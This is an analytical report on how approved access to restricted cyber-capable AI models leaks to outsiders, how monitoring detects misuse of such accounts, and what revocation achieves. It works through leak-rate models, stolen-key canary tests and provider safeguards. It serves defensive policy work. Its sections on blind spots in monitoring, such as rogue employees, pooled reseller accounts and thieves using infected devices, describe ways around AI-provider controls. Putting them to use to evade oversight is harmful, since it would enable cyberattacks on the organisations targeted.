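The rate for corrupt dealers is the most useful starting point for estimating how many approved users will deliberately sell or misuse their access. It is a minimum, and a provider should prepare for a rate several times higher. One in five patients have shared opioids, which is a reasonable upper limit for the share of users who will casually lend their access.

Leaks from AI accounts are probably also concentrated in a few accounts. In gun trafficking, most traffickers moved a handful of guns and a few moved hundreds. The amount of access leaked varies at least as much between an AI account lent to a friend and one connected to a relay. A provider could therefore have a low leak rate per account and still lose most of its control through two or three accounts. Looking for those accounts would work better than trying to lower the average.

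The 0.8% of handguns and the 0.69% of oxycodone shouldn't be applied to AI accounts or outputs, because they count physical items, which one person gives up when another receives them. The supply shares, such as where prisoners got their guns, are even less useful, because the fraction of AI-assisted attacks that depend on a leaked exemption will vary with the quality of alternatives such as public models and exploits for sale.

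The interception rate for criminal money can't provide a percentage for AI either, because it depends on how courts and police seize assets. The two years between a handgun's sale and its recovery in a crime also don't show how fast an exemption spreads, because an AI account holder can share it by sending a message, whereas a gun has to be handed over in person.

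## How quickly does an exemption spread beyond its intended holders?

Without a measured leak rate, any estimate of how fast an exemption spreads has to start from assumptions. Suppose N people hold an exemption and each leaks it r times a year on average. Suppose also that this rate stays constant and that holders leak independently of one another.

The probability that one holder goes t years without a leak is then exp(−rt). For all N holders, it is exp(−Nrt), so the probability of at least one leak within t years is 1 − exp(−Nrt). The expected wait for the first leak is 1/(Nr) years.

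Each cell in the table gives the chance of at least one leak within a year, then the expected wait for the first.

| Holders | r = 0.05% | r = 0.5% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1%; 80 years | 12%; 8 years | 71%; 10 months |
| 75 | 4%; 27 years | 31%; 2.7 years | 98%; 3 months |
| 10,000 | 99%; 10 weeks | Nearly 100%; 1 week | Nearly 100%; 18 hours |

All three rates are assumptions. The middle one is one leak a year per 200 holders, counting everything from stolen sessions to favors for friends. That is about 15 times the rate at which US gun dealers came under investigation for trafficking. The first two rows match the seat limits on Anthropic's upper tiers, and 10,000 is an invented size for a whole program.

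At the middle rate, a single approved firm could easily go years without a leak, but a program with 10,000 holders should expect one almost every week. Even if holders were ten times as careful, the program would probably have a leak within a few months.

### Open leaks and lasting copies

An outsider can use a leaked account until somebody closes it. If a fraction r of N holders' accounts leak each year, and each leak stays open for an average of D years, about NrD leaks are open at any moment. With 10,000 holders, a leak rate of 0.5% a year and an average delay of two weeks, about two leaks are open at a time. Halving the delay reduces the number of open leaks as much as halving the leak rate does, and a provider probably has more control over the delay.

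The number of people who have received outputs through a leak never falls. If each leak gives an exploit to three people who keep it, the program with 10,000 holders adds 150 such people a year and reaches 450 after three years, even though only about two leaks are open at any time. By then, patches will have made some of those exploits nearly useless.

The number of outsiders with access can be much larger than the number of open leaks, because one leak can reach many people. Suppose 99 leaks in 100 reach one person each, and the other reaches a relay with 300 customers. The average is about four outsiders per leak, so two open leaks would give access to about eight outsiders on average. The actual number would usually be two, and occasionally about 300.

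### Where the assumptions fail

Some holders are more likely to leak than others, and attackers look for the weakest. Suppose 74 of a firm's 75 testers each leak at 0.1% a year, and the other, who works on a malware-infected home computer, leaks at 30%. The average rate is about 0.5%, and the firm has about a one-in-three chance of a leak within a year. Removing that one tester would cut the chance to 7%, while extra training for the other 74 would barely change it. A larger program is also more likely to include someone like that.

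Leaks can also come in batches, because many customers depend on the same vendor or reseller. A single mistake at Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies, exposed many customers at once, though it leaked prompts instead of accounts. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI notified customers that the incident involved some of the prompts they had sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent had published a credential to a private store of prompt samples, and that an intruder downloaded the samples.

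Leaks that come in batches make a program look safer than it is. Suppose a program has one vendor breach every two years on average, exposing 100 accounts each time, instead of 50 separate single-account leaks a year. The average is still 50 accounts a year, but the chance of any leak in a given year falls from nearly 100% to 39%. A provider could have two or three quiet years and wrongly conclude that its customers are careful.

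Later holders may be less carefully vetted than the first. If the first 100 holders leak at a rate of 0.1% a year and the next 9,900 at 0.5%, a forecast based on the first group would predict ten leaks a year among all 10,000 holders, but the program would have about 50.

It can also be hard to say who counts as a holder. If each of the roughly 50 organizations approved for Mythos Preview had a 0.5% chance of leaking access per year, the chance of a leak on the first day would have been about 0.07%. Counting 2,000 individual users instead, at the same rate, raises it to 2.7%. The Discord group reportedly got in on the first day through a vendor's contractor. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that the count of holders should include vendors' staff as well as customers'.

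### Timing the theft of planted credentials

Security researchers can time a leak by causing one. They expose a decoy credential, often called a canary token, and record when someone tries to use it. Four such tests used keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock:

- The security company Permiso posted a key on GitHub and logged what happened, according to Krebs on Security (2024).
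- Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes the deliberate leak of working keys with limited permissions.
- A test described on longform.social put decoy keys on an AI research system for five days in May 2026.
- hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a group of decoy servers that gave about 50 keys to thieves between August 29 and September 3.

The tests started their clocks at different points.

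| Test | Clock starts when | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Permiso | The researchers post the key | Minutes |
| Entro Security | The researchers leak the key | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| longform.social | A thief takes the key | 30 to 105 seconds, in six cases |
| hrbrmstr | A thief takes the key | 10 seconds, in two cases |

The last two times show that some thieves use software that tries a key almost as soon as it has one, well before a person could read an alert and respond. These times are shorter partly because they exclude the time the thief took to find the key, so they aren't evidence that thieves have become much faster since 2024.

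The first use of a stolen key is often a test. In one of hrbrmstr's two cases, the thief's software sent 19 requests to the cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family, and AWS denied them all because the decoy key had no permissions. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief might have been checking the key before selling it, looking for free AI use, or finding out what else it gave access to. The software also searched for files where developers keep OpenAI and Anthropic credentials.

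Stolen keys can also spread quickly. In the longform.social test, separate machines kept trying the stolen keys for at least 17 hours after the researchers shut down the system.

These tests don't help to estimate r, because the researchers leaked the keys on purpose. The tests also cover only keys left where thieves' software can find them, so they miss a login that a tester gives privately to a friend. They do suggest that once a thief's software finds a key, the key is at risk for nearly the whole time it stays valid.

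A leaked key can stay usable for a long time. In Permiso's test, AWS blocked the misuse about 42 days after the first use, according to The Stack, and about 35 hours after attempted requests rose into the thousands. Permiso had deliberately left the key active despite AWS's warning that it was exposed, so an owner who wanted to stop the thief could have done so much sooner. But many owners evidently don't disable their leaked keys. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that in August 2026, the company retested 10,616 keys that had become public over the previous four years, and 88% still worked.

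With a delay of 42 days, the program with 10,000 holders would have about six leaks open at a time instead of two. Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys prevents such a long delay for a stolen key, but doesn't limit how long someone can lend out an account.

### Two million prompts with secrets inside

The largest planted-credential test of AI services looked for a different kind of leak. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent prompts containing canary tokens to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by Dragos's chief research officer, reports that the two million prompts revealed three breached providers. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), each prompt carried its own secrets, such as a web link and a working AWS key to an empty account, so Dragos could tell which prompt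 a secret came from if anyone used it.

The test measured whether someone read a prompt and acted on its contents. It didn't measure the theft of AI accounts, and nothing in the published reports suggests that any of the prompts went through a verified-access tier.

Attackers were stealing data from three companies that host AI models. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July and reports that none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. KBY Technologies adds that one attacker had apparently broken into two of the companies, because someone used secrets from both together on a single rented server, which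 is another sign that leaks aren't independent.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where resellers compete to run models cheaply, some recorded customers' prompts and tried the passwords they found. Systems at an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than a tried password, because security software opens links automatically. MiniMax gave that explanation for some of its own traffic, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

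In one case, people clearly saw a stored prompt. According to KBY Technologies, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted a link from it in a workplace chat. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, responded by removing three of those companies. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (connection points for particular models), some only as a precaution, and found no breach of its own systems.

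The published accounts don't give the share of providers or prompts that leaked, so the test can't provide a value for r either. But it shows that outputs could leak through a company that relays them, even if every approved user is honest and careful. Anthropic offers Defense Access and Red Team Access both directly and through some third-party platforms, and each platform that relays requests is another place where an exploit could be copied.

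### Widening by decision

Official decisions have also given many more users access to restricted models. These users are entitled to that access, unlike people who get it through a leak. The table shows who could officially use Claude Mythos models in 2026.

| Date | Who could use them |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations that Anthropic selected could use Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic was offering Mythos to 150 more organizations |
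| June 9 | A small group of trusted partners could use the new Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Nobody could use Mythos 5, after the US government's order |
| June 26 | Some US organizations could use Mythos 5 again; the government lifted its controls four days later |
| October 6 | Organizations and individuals approved for the Cyber Verification Program could use Mythos 5.1 |

The last step widened eligibility the most. Until October 6, Anthropic's program covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. Since then, every tier has included Mythos models, and individuals on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans can apply for Defense Access. In six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organizations to accepting applications from independent researchers and bug hunters with a paid plan and a photo ID.

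The exemption did not widen as much as access to the models, because individuals still can't get the two upper tiers.

OpenAI's program grew over the same months, from a single cyber model in April to Daybreak Blue and Red in August. That month, OpenAI acknowledged that reduced safeguards increase the risk of misuse, but argued that defenders everywhere needed the models before attackers used AI on a large scale.

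For Mythos Preview, official decisions spread access much further than the known leak did. Each decision also increases the number of organizations that could leak access. If organizations leak at a constant rate, going from 50 to 200 of them quadruples the expected number of leaks. The rate may also rise, since an independent researcher has no employer to secure the computer or notice odd behavior. But an attacker gains less from a Defense account than from a Red Team account, and a researcher who can apply for access has less reason to borrow someone else's.

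### Has anyone published a leak rate?

No AI company appears to have published a leak rate for a verified-access tier. Outsiders also don't know how many members OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs have, because OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's guide to its program omit the number.

A provider couldn't show that a small program's leak rate is low, even if it published everything. If each holder had a 6% chance of leaking in a year, a program with 50 holders would still have about a one in 20 chance of going the year without a leak, so a year without leaks rules out only rates above 6%. To rule out rates above 0.5% with the same confidence, the provider would need 600 holders to go a year without a leak. It would also have to be sure of noticing any leak, and Anthropic apparently learned of the Mythos Preview leak from a reporter.

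## What misuse of an approved account can monitoring detect?

Monitoring relies on two kinds of signal. Account signals are the device, the location, the hours, the volume of use, and whether several sessions are running at once. They help to show whether the usual person is present. For example, a malware analyst's account might suddenly connect from another country. Content signals help to show whether the work fits the approval, such as when the analyst, at the usual desk, starts asking how to break into a power station's control system.

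A provider can record account signals without storing the text of any conversation. To detect content signals, software or a person has to read the prompts, often many of them together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In her example, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each request might seem acceptable on its own, but together they could indicate an attack.

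### Signals for four kinds of leak

| Leak | Account signals | Content signals |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen session | New device or location, odd hours, use in two distant places at once | Work unlike the owner's |
| Pooled account | Very high volume, many simultaneous sessions | Unrelated projects, several languages |
| Rogue employee | Usually none | A target that has nothing to do with the employer's work |
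| Output passed on | None | None at the time; perhaps a match if the code turns up later |

The best evidence of a stolen session is activity from two places at nearly the same time. If the owner is working in Denver and the same session sends a request from Lisbon ten minutes later, somebody else is probably using it. But a thief who works through the owner's infected computer has the right device and location, so only unusual hours or content can reveal the theft. Penetration testers are also harder to monitor than most office workers, because they travel to clients and often work from rented servers. Anthropic's rule that Red Team Access users work on devices their organization controls should help, since it makes an unfamiliar device much more suspicious.

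An account shared by many people stands out by its volume of use. Round-the-clock use is weaker evidence of sharing than it once was, because an honest tester may leave AI agents running overnight. A mixture of projects that no single person would have is a better sign, although a reseller can make it harder to spot by spreading each customer's requests over many accounts. Lending an account to one friend in the same line of work may not noticeably change either the volume or the mix of projects.

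To detect a rogue employee, the provider has to rely on the content of the employee's requests, and it usually doesn't know who the firm's clients are. It could ask firms to register the systems they have been hired to test and flag requests that name any other system. That would catch a tester who names a hospital the firm hasn't registered, but not one who asks for an exploit against a common program without naming a target.

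When an approved user passes a model's output to someone else, the provider sees almost no trace of it. The provider can detect this only if someone sends it code from an attack while it still has the conversation that produced the code. In the Shellter case, such samples took more than two months to reach the developers. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days would have lost the relevant one by then, unless its systems had already flagged it.

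### How the exemption weakens the alarm

A request for a working exploit is itself a warning sign on an ordinary account, but penetration testers get approved accounts so that they can make such requests.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, thieves control 20 of them, and every thief asks for an exploit. If these are ordinary accounts and only one honest user in 500 makes such a request, about 20 honest users also ask, so half of the people asking are thieves. If the accounts belong to approved testers and nine in ten honest users ask for exploits, about 9,000 honest users make the same request as the 20 thieves, so the request is almost no help in identifying the stolen accounts.

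Houze's example has the same problem, because finding a weakness, getting remote access and evading security tools is also a fair description of an authorized penetration test.

Some automated checks still apply to approved accounts. Anthropic's program requires by default that people can review automated safety flags, so its software evidently still flags approved users. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak users may still have a request blocked, slowed or sent to a fallback model if it looks high-risk or too ambiguous. These checks can fail. Helton (2026) reported in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude still answered prohibited requests after Anthropic had approved the account.

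Comparing users with their own past work is more promising. A tester who suddenly asks about hospital software after six months on banking apps stands out, though the usual explanation will be a new client.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when compromised accounts are rare. Take the same 10,000 accounts, 20 of them compromised, and a detector that catches 90% of the compromised accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

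- True alerts: 90% of 20, or 18.
- False alerts: 1% of 9,980, or about 100.
- Share of alerts that are right: 18 out of 118, or about 15%.

The figure of twenty may be too high, because at the leak rate of 0.5% a year and the two-week delay assumed earlier, only about two of the 10,000 accounts would be open to outsiders at any moment. The same detector would then produce about two true alerts and 100 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

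If a person takes half an hour to review each alert, 118 alerts take 59 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $5,900, or about $330 for each compromised account found. This is cheap if the detector runs once a month. If it runs every day and flags different people each time, the provider needs more than seven full-time reviewers. They will spend most of their time on honest customers and may start to dismiss alerts out of habit.

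Monitoring also burdens honest users, because a stranger may read their work or the system may interrupt it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

A second signal can improve the odds enormously. Suppose it is just as accurate as the first, and the provider reviews only accounts that trigger both:

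| Which accounts the provider reviews | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that trigger the first signal | 18 | About 100 | 15% |
| Those that trigger both signals | About 16 | About 1 | 94% |
| Those that trigger either signal | About 20 | About 199 | 9% |

The improvement depends on the signals being independent, meaning that a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely. Many account signals aren't independent. A tester who flies to a client in Singapore has a new location, new hours and perhaps a new laptop, all for one innocent reason, so the three signals together are little more evidence of misuse than one alone. Combining an account signal with a content signal should work better, because a business trip doesn't normally change the kind of work someone does.

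A provider that reviews only accounts with both account signals and suspicious content will miss nearly every rogue employee, since they rarely trigger the account signals. To catch them, it needs a separate queue for suspicious content from familiar devices and has to accept more false alerts there.

### What Anthropic keeps and who can read it

Some business customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider discards prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks, according to its page on these agreements. A result can record that something looked wrong, but a reviewer can't go back and read what the user asked.

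On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to let it retain their data for 30 days in order to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

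A thirty-day window is long enough to link requests that an attacker makes over a weekend, but it is much less useful against someone like Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's tools over about three years.

Anthropic requires data retention by default for the Cyber Verification Program. However, organizations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the program with zero retention, as long as the work is internal.

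Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags, so Anthropic limits the program there to organizations it has already exempted from retention. This is reasonable if Anthropic exempts only customers it knows well, but it means trusting a customer's own security in place of monitoring.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic announced a system meant to let it monitor customers without holding their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works:

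1. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks and the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find something, the alert goes to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read anything.

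The main advantage over ordinary zero retention is that monitoring can connect activity across requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A system that discards each request immediately would have trouble identifying that activity as one operation.

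Each alert is a "Safety Case" that the customer can feed into its existing security software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's staff have to look up the conversations in their own storage. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now also has to provide staff to review the alerts.

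Splitting that queue among firms makes it manageable. A firm with 75 testers would get less than one false alert on average each time the detector in the earlier example ran, and its staff could quickly check whether a target belonged to a real client, which Anthropic's reviewers often couldn't do. But each firm would see too few real cases for its reviewers to get much practice, and no firm could see that a dozen others had received the same odd alert.

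A customer could also repeat Trenchant's mistake, because the people who hold an exemption may work in the same department that receives the alerts. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) says that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. That is some protection, but Anthropic's staff can't read the conversation, so they would be relying on the customer's version of it. A customer could reduce the risk by sending alerts about its security team to somebody outside the team, such as its lawyers or auditors.

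The system was not in general use in early December 2026. Anthropic had opened a public beta to eligible customers on November 23, according to Abdullahi. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms the system covers and says Microsoft's will follow, but in early December Anthropic still told Bedrock customers, in its guide to the Cyber Verification Program, to wait for the system. Filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

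### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue and Red in August with identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations listed as controls. It promised better monitoring within weeks but didn't describe what the monitoring looks for. It also urged customers to turn on "auto-review" in Codex, its coding tool, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before the AI agent carries them out. Customers can also limit which systems an agent may access. These settings are useful against an agent that acts outside an agreed test, but less so against a dishonest administrator, who may be able to change them.

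*Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. The model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from them, and the monitoring systems use more context. This is a sensible response to the base-rate problem, because 20 compromised accounts are much easier to find among 500 higher-risk accounts than among 10,000 accounts. It works only if the compromised accounts are classified as higher-risk, and a long-standing account at a respected firm probably won't be classified that way.

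On its help page, OpenAI treats cyber access and data retention as separate settings for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model, so a customer could have both an exemption and zero retention.

For such customers, OpenAI is developing Private Safety Processing, a system close to Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against an account. Because OpenAI receives this information too, a rogue employee can't hide an alert from it by intercepting the customer's copy. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout in September, but it is unclear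 whether it kept to that schedule.

### Confidentiality

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule because keeping their data with Anthropic conflicted with privacy rules. Some of these organizations must follow rules on who may see particular material, such as privileged legal documents, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic should not read it. They may also have to notify every client and rewrite contracts when they add a company that stores sensitive data.

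Security firms have another reason to worry, because their prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet. If a provider keeps a month of such prompts from thousands of testers, intelligence agencies would want to steal them. The Dragos test showed that attackers do steal prompts from companies that host AI models.

Anthropic replied that it has never trained its models on business customers' data without permission, and that detecting sophisticated attacks required retaining data. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI previewed its alternative days later, and within two weeks Anthropic had announced its own. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until its new system was ready, suspending for them a safeguard that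 it had called essential in August.

Both replacements do more to answer the objection about who reads the data than the objection about whether the monitoring works. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's design is feasible but hard to verify, and that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. He added that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information. The data therefore still exists somewhere, and an intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might be able to read it, or delete it before anyone investigates.

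Confidentiality is a strong reason to let a bank keep its own records when it uses a model with full safeguards, but a weaker reason to excuse a Red Team customer from outside review. The Red Team exemption has already removed most of the refusals that would otherwise limit a thief or a rogue tester. A customer that wants both the exemption and freedom from outside review should at least have to show that someone independent of its testers reads the alerts.

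## What can revocation recover once access has spread?

Once someone confirms that an outsider is using an exemption, the provider can revoke the access. The outsider then gets no more answers from the model but keeps any they have already saved. Revocation therefore limits an outsider who was planning months of use a lot, but does almost nothing against one who wanted a single exploit and already has it.

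### From one session to a whole model

Saved outputs survive every action in the table, so the last column lists only the ways an outsider might still get new ones.

| Action | How fast it works | Honest users it interrupts | What the outsider may still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | Usually minutes | The owner, who has to log in again | The password, or malware that can copy the next session token |
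| Cancel an API key | Usually minutes | Everyone whose software uses that key | Other keys and open sessions |
| Close an account | Usually minutes | The owner | Other accounts |
| Remove an organization | Quickly, once the provider decides | All its approved users | Access through another organization |
| Withdraw a model | About 90 minutes in June 2026 | Everyone who uses the model | Other models |

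If a service doesn't check each token against a central list, it may accept a stolen token until it expires, so ending a session can take longer. The account owner also has to clean the infected computer before logging in again, or the thief may copy the new token.

OpenAI warns that changes to Daybreak access for API projects can take up to 15 minutes to apply. That is fast enough against a person typing prompts, but the thieves in Google's case made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of over 15,000 every 15 minutes.

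A provider can also withdraw the exemption and leave the account open. This is easier on an honest user but risky if a thief is logged in. When individuals lose access to Daybreak, OpenAI doesn't delete their ChatGPT accounts or existing chats. A thief with a live session could still read exploits that the owner requested months earlier, so someone has to end the session too.

An organization's administrator can often act more precisely than the provider. OpenAI lets workspace owners limit Daybreak to specific roles and groups, so they can cut off one tester without affecting the rest. On Anthropic's Team plans, the exemption applies to everyone, so the administrator would have to remove the tester from the plan. Anthropic also requires a separate application for each Claude organization, so a company may have several approvals, and removing one doesn't affect the others.

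Withdrawing a whole model stops leaks that nobody has found yet, but it also takes the model away from everyone else. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic on June 12. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The suspension frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 only after months of negotiations. Techzine reports that Washington had complicated those negotiations.

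Even that shutdown left some access in place. Anthropic's other models kept running, and some of the roughly 200 organizations in Project Glasswing kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. If one of those organizations had been leaking access to Mythos Preview, the shutdown might not have stopped the leak.

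### What the companies may do to an approved user

OpenAI's terms for organizations let it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or its business. It may suspend or end access, demand more documents, add conditions to continued use, and go to court. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approved user's access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

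The clearest published case of an approved organization losing access involved no alleged misuse. In early June 2026, Anthropic added SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, to Project Glasswing. Shortly afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access to Mythos because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites Wired. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. The government was concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy.

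Anthropic evidently could remove an organization quickly, though people involved disagree about how much pressure the government applied. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company revoked a global telecom company's access without any such threat. But Anthropic was acting on a government request that identified the organization and the reason for removing it. A provider that suspects one tester at a 75-seat firm first has to work out whether the firm is at fault.

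OpenAI has revoked approved individuals' access because of its own mistake. It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected users, and invited them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. This is probably what users discussed on OpenAI's forum in August. One user reports in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they suddenly lost access on August 19. Another describes in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* losing it without warning after more than a month, then being told when they reverified that they were ineligible.

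OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it removed, or whether the fault let in people the company should have rejected. If it did, some of them may have used the exemption for weeks. Neither company appears to have publicly reported removing a member of its current program for misuse.

### How much use a cutoff prevents

Suppose a thief steals access that would otherwise have lasted 90 days, and the provider cuts it off after 14. If the thief would have used it at a steady rate, revocation prevents 76 of the 90 days of use, or about 84%.

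Now suppose the thief wanted a few particular exploits and, without a cutoff, would do 80% of the work in the first two days and the rest evenly over the other 88. About 83% of the work would be done by day 14, so cutting off access then would prevent only 17%.

| Provider cuts access after | Use prevented, steady thief | Use prevented, hurried thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 60% |
| 2 days | 98% | 20% |
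| 14 days | 84% | 17% |
| 30 days | 67% | 14% |

A provider that cuts its response time from two weeks to two days gains almost nothing against the hurried thief, but cutting it from two days to one helps far more. Someone reselling computing time is more like the steady thief, while someone who breaks into a Red Team account to attack a particular company is probably more like the hurried one. The provider usually can't tell which it is dealing with, so it has good reason to suspend first and investigate afterwards, at least when the evidence of theft is strong.

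The percentages measure use, which is a poor measure of harm. If an attacker got the one working exploit against a hospital on the first morning, preventing 99% of later requests would not protect the hospital from it.

### Why bans barely interrupt a reseller

Anthropic found that resellers replace banned accounts. Suppose a reseller's account survives for 30 days and the reseller needs one day to replace it. Bans then keep the account offline for one day in 31, or about 3% of the time. The reseller's customers may not notice the outage, because a reseller that pools accounts can send their requests through the others.

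Bans still cost the reseller money. Russian middlemen reportedly charge about $60 to get past an identity check, so replacing one account about 12 times a year costs roughly $700. If the provider banned each account after three days instead of 30, the account would be offline a quarter of the time, and the reseller would need about 91 replacements a year, costing about $5,500. Faster detection therefore hurts a reseller much more by raising costs than by causing downtime.

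A ban keeps a reseller offline longer in verified tiers, because a new account takes longer to approve. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access applications in two weeks. If a reseller's Red Team account lasted 30 days and the reseller applied for a new one only after the ban, it would be offline for 14 days in every 44, or about 32% of the time. For Defense Access, which has a two-day target, the figure is about 6%. A reseller with a spare approved account avoids the gap, but spares are harder to get in the upper tiers, which require much more evidence.

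A provider can cut off more access by closing linked accounts together than by closing them one at a time. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Closing every account that shares a payment card also removes the reseller's backup accounts. Anthropic also says it passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, because resellers spread their accounts over several platforms and can otherwise move their customers from one to another.

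### The campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

The best-measured attempt to take a security tool back from criminals involves Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012. Penetration testers use it to imitate an intruder already inside a network. According to Cybersecurity Dive, criminals and government hackers use cracked (unauthorized) copies, mostly of older versions, to control infected computers remotely and keep their access.

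In 2021, attackers using a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool, took over more than 80% of the IT system of Ireland's Health Service Executive and forced the organization of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft reported that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, couldn't delete the program from criminals' computers. In 2023 it worked with Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organizations share information about threats, to target the servers that the cracked copies ran on. By early April, the three had a court order allowing them to seize domains associated with criminal use of the tool, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023).

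The partners worked in roughly these steps:

1. They searched the internet for servers running unauthorized copies and verified what they found.
2. They sent a takedown notice to the company hosting the server, and kept sending notices until the copy was gone.
3. They seized malicious domains and redirected the traffic, so that infected computers could no longer reach the criminals.
4. They watched the cleaned-up sites in case a copy reappeared.

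Police joined the effort in July 2024 through Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency with agencies from six other countries. They flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them, or 86%.

Two years into the campaign against unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80%. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. After a copy was detected, taking it down took less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of that speed to automated identification, verification and notices.

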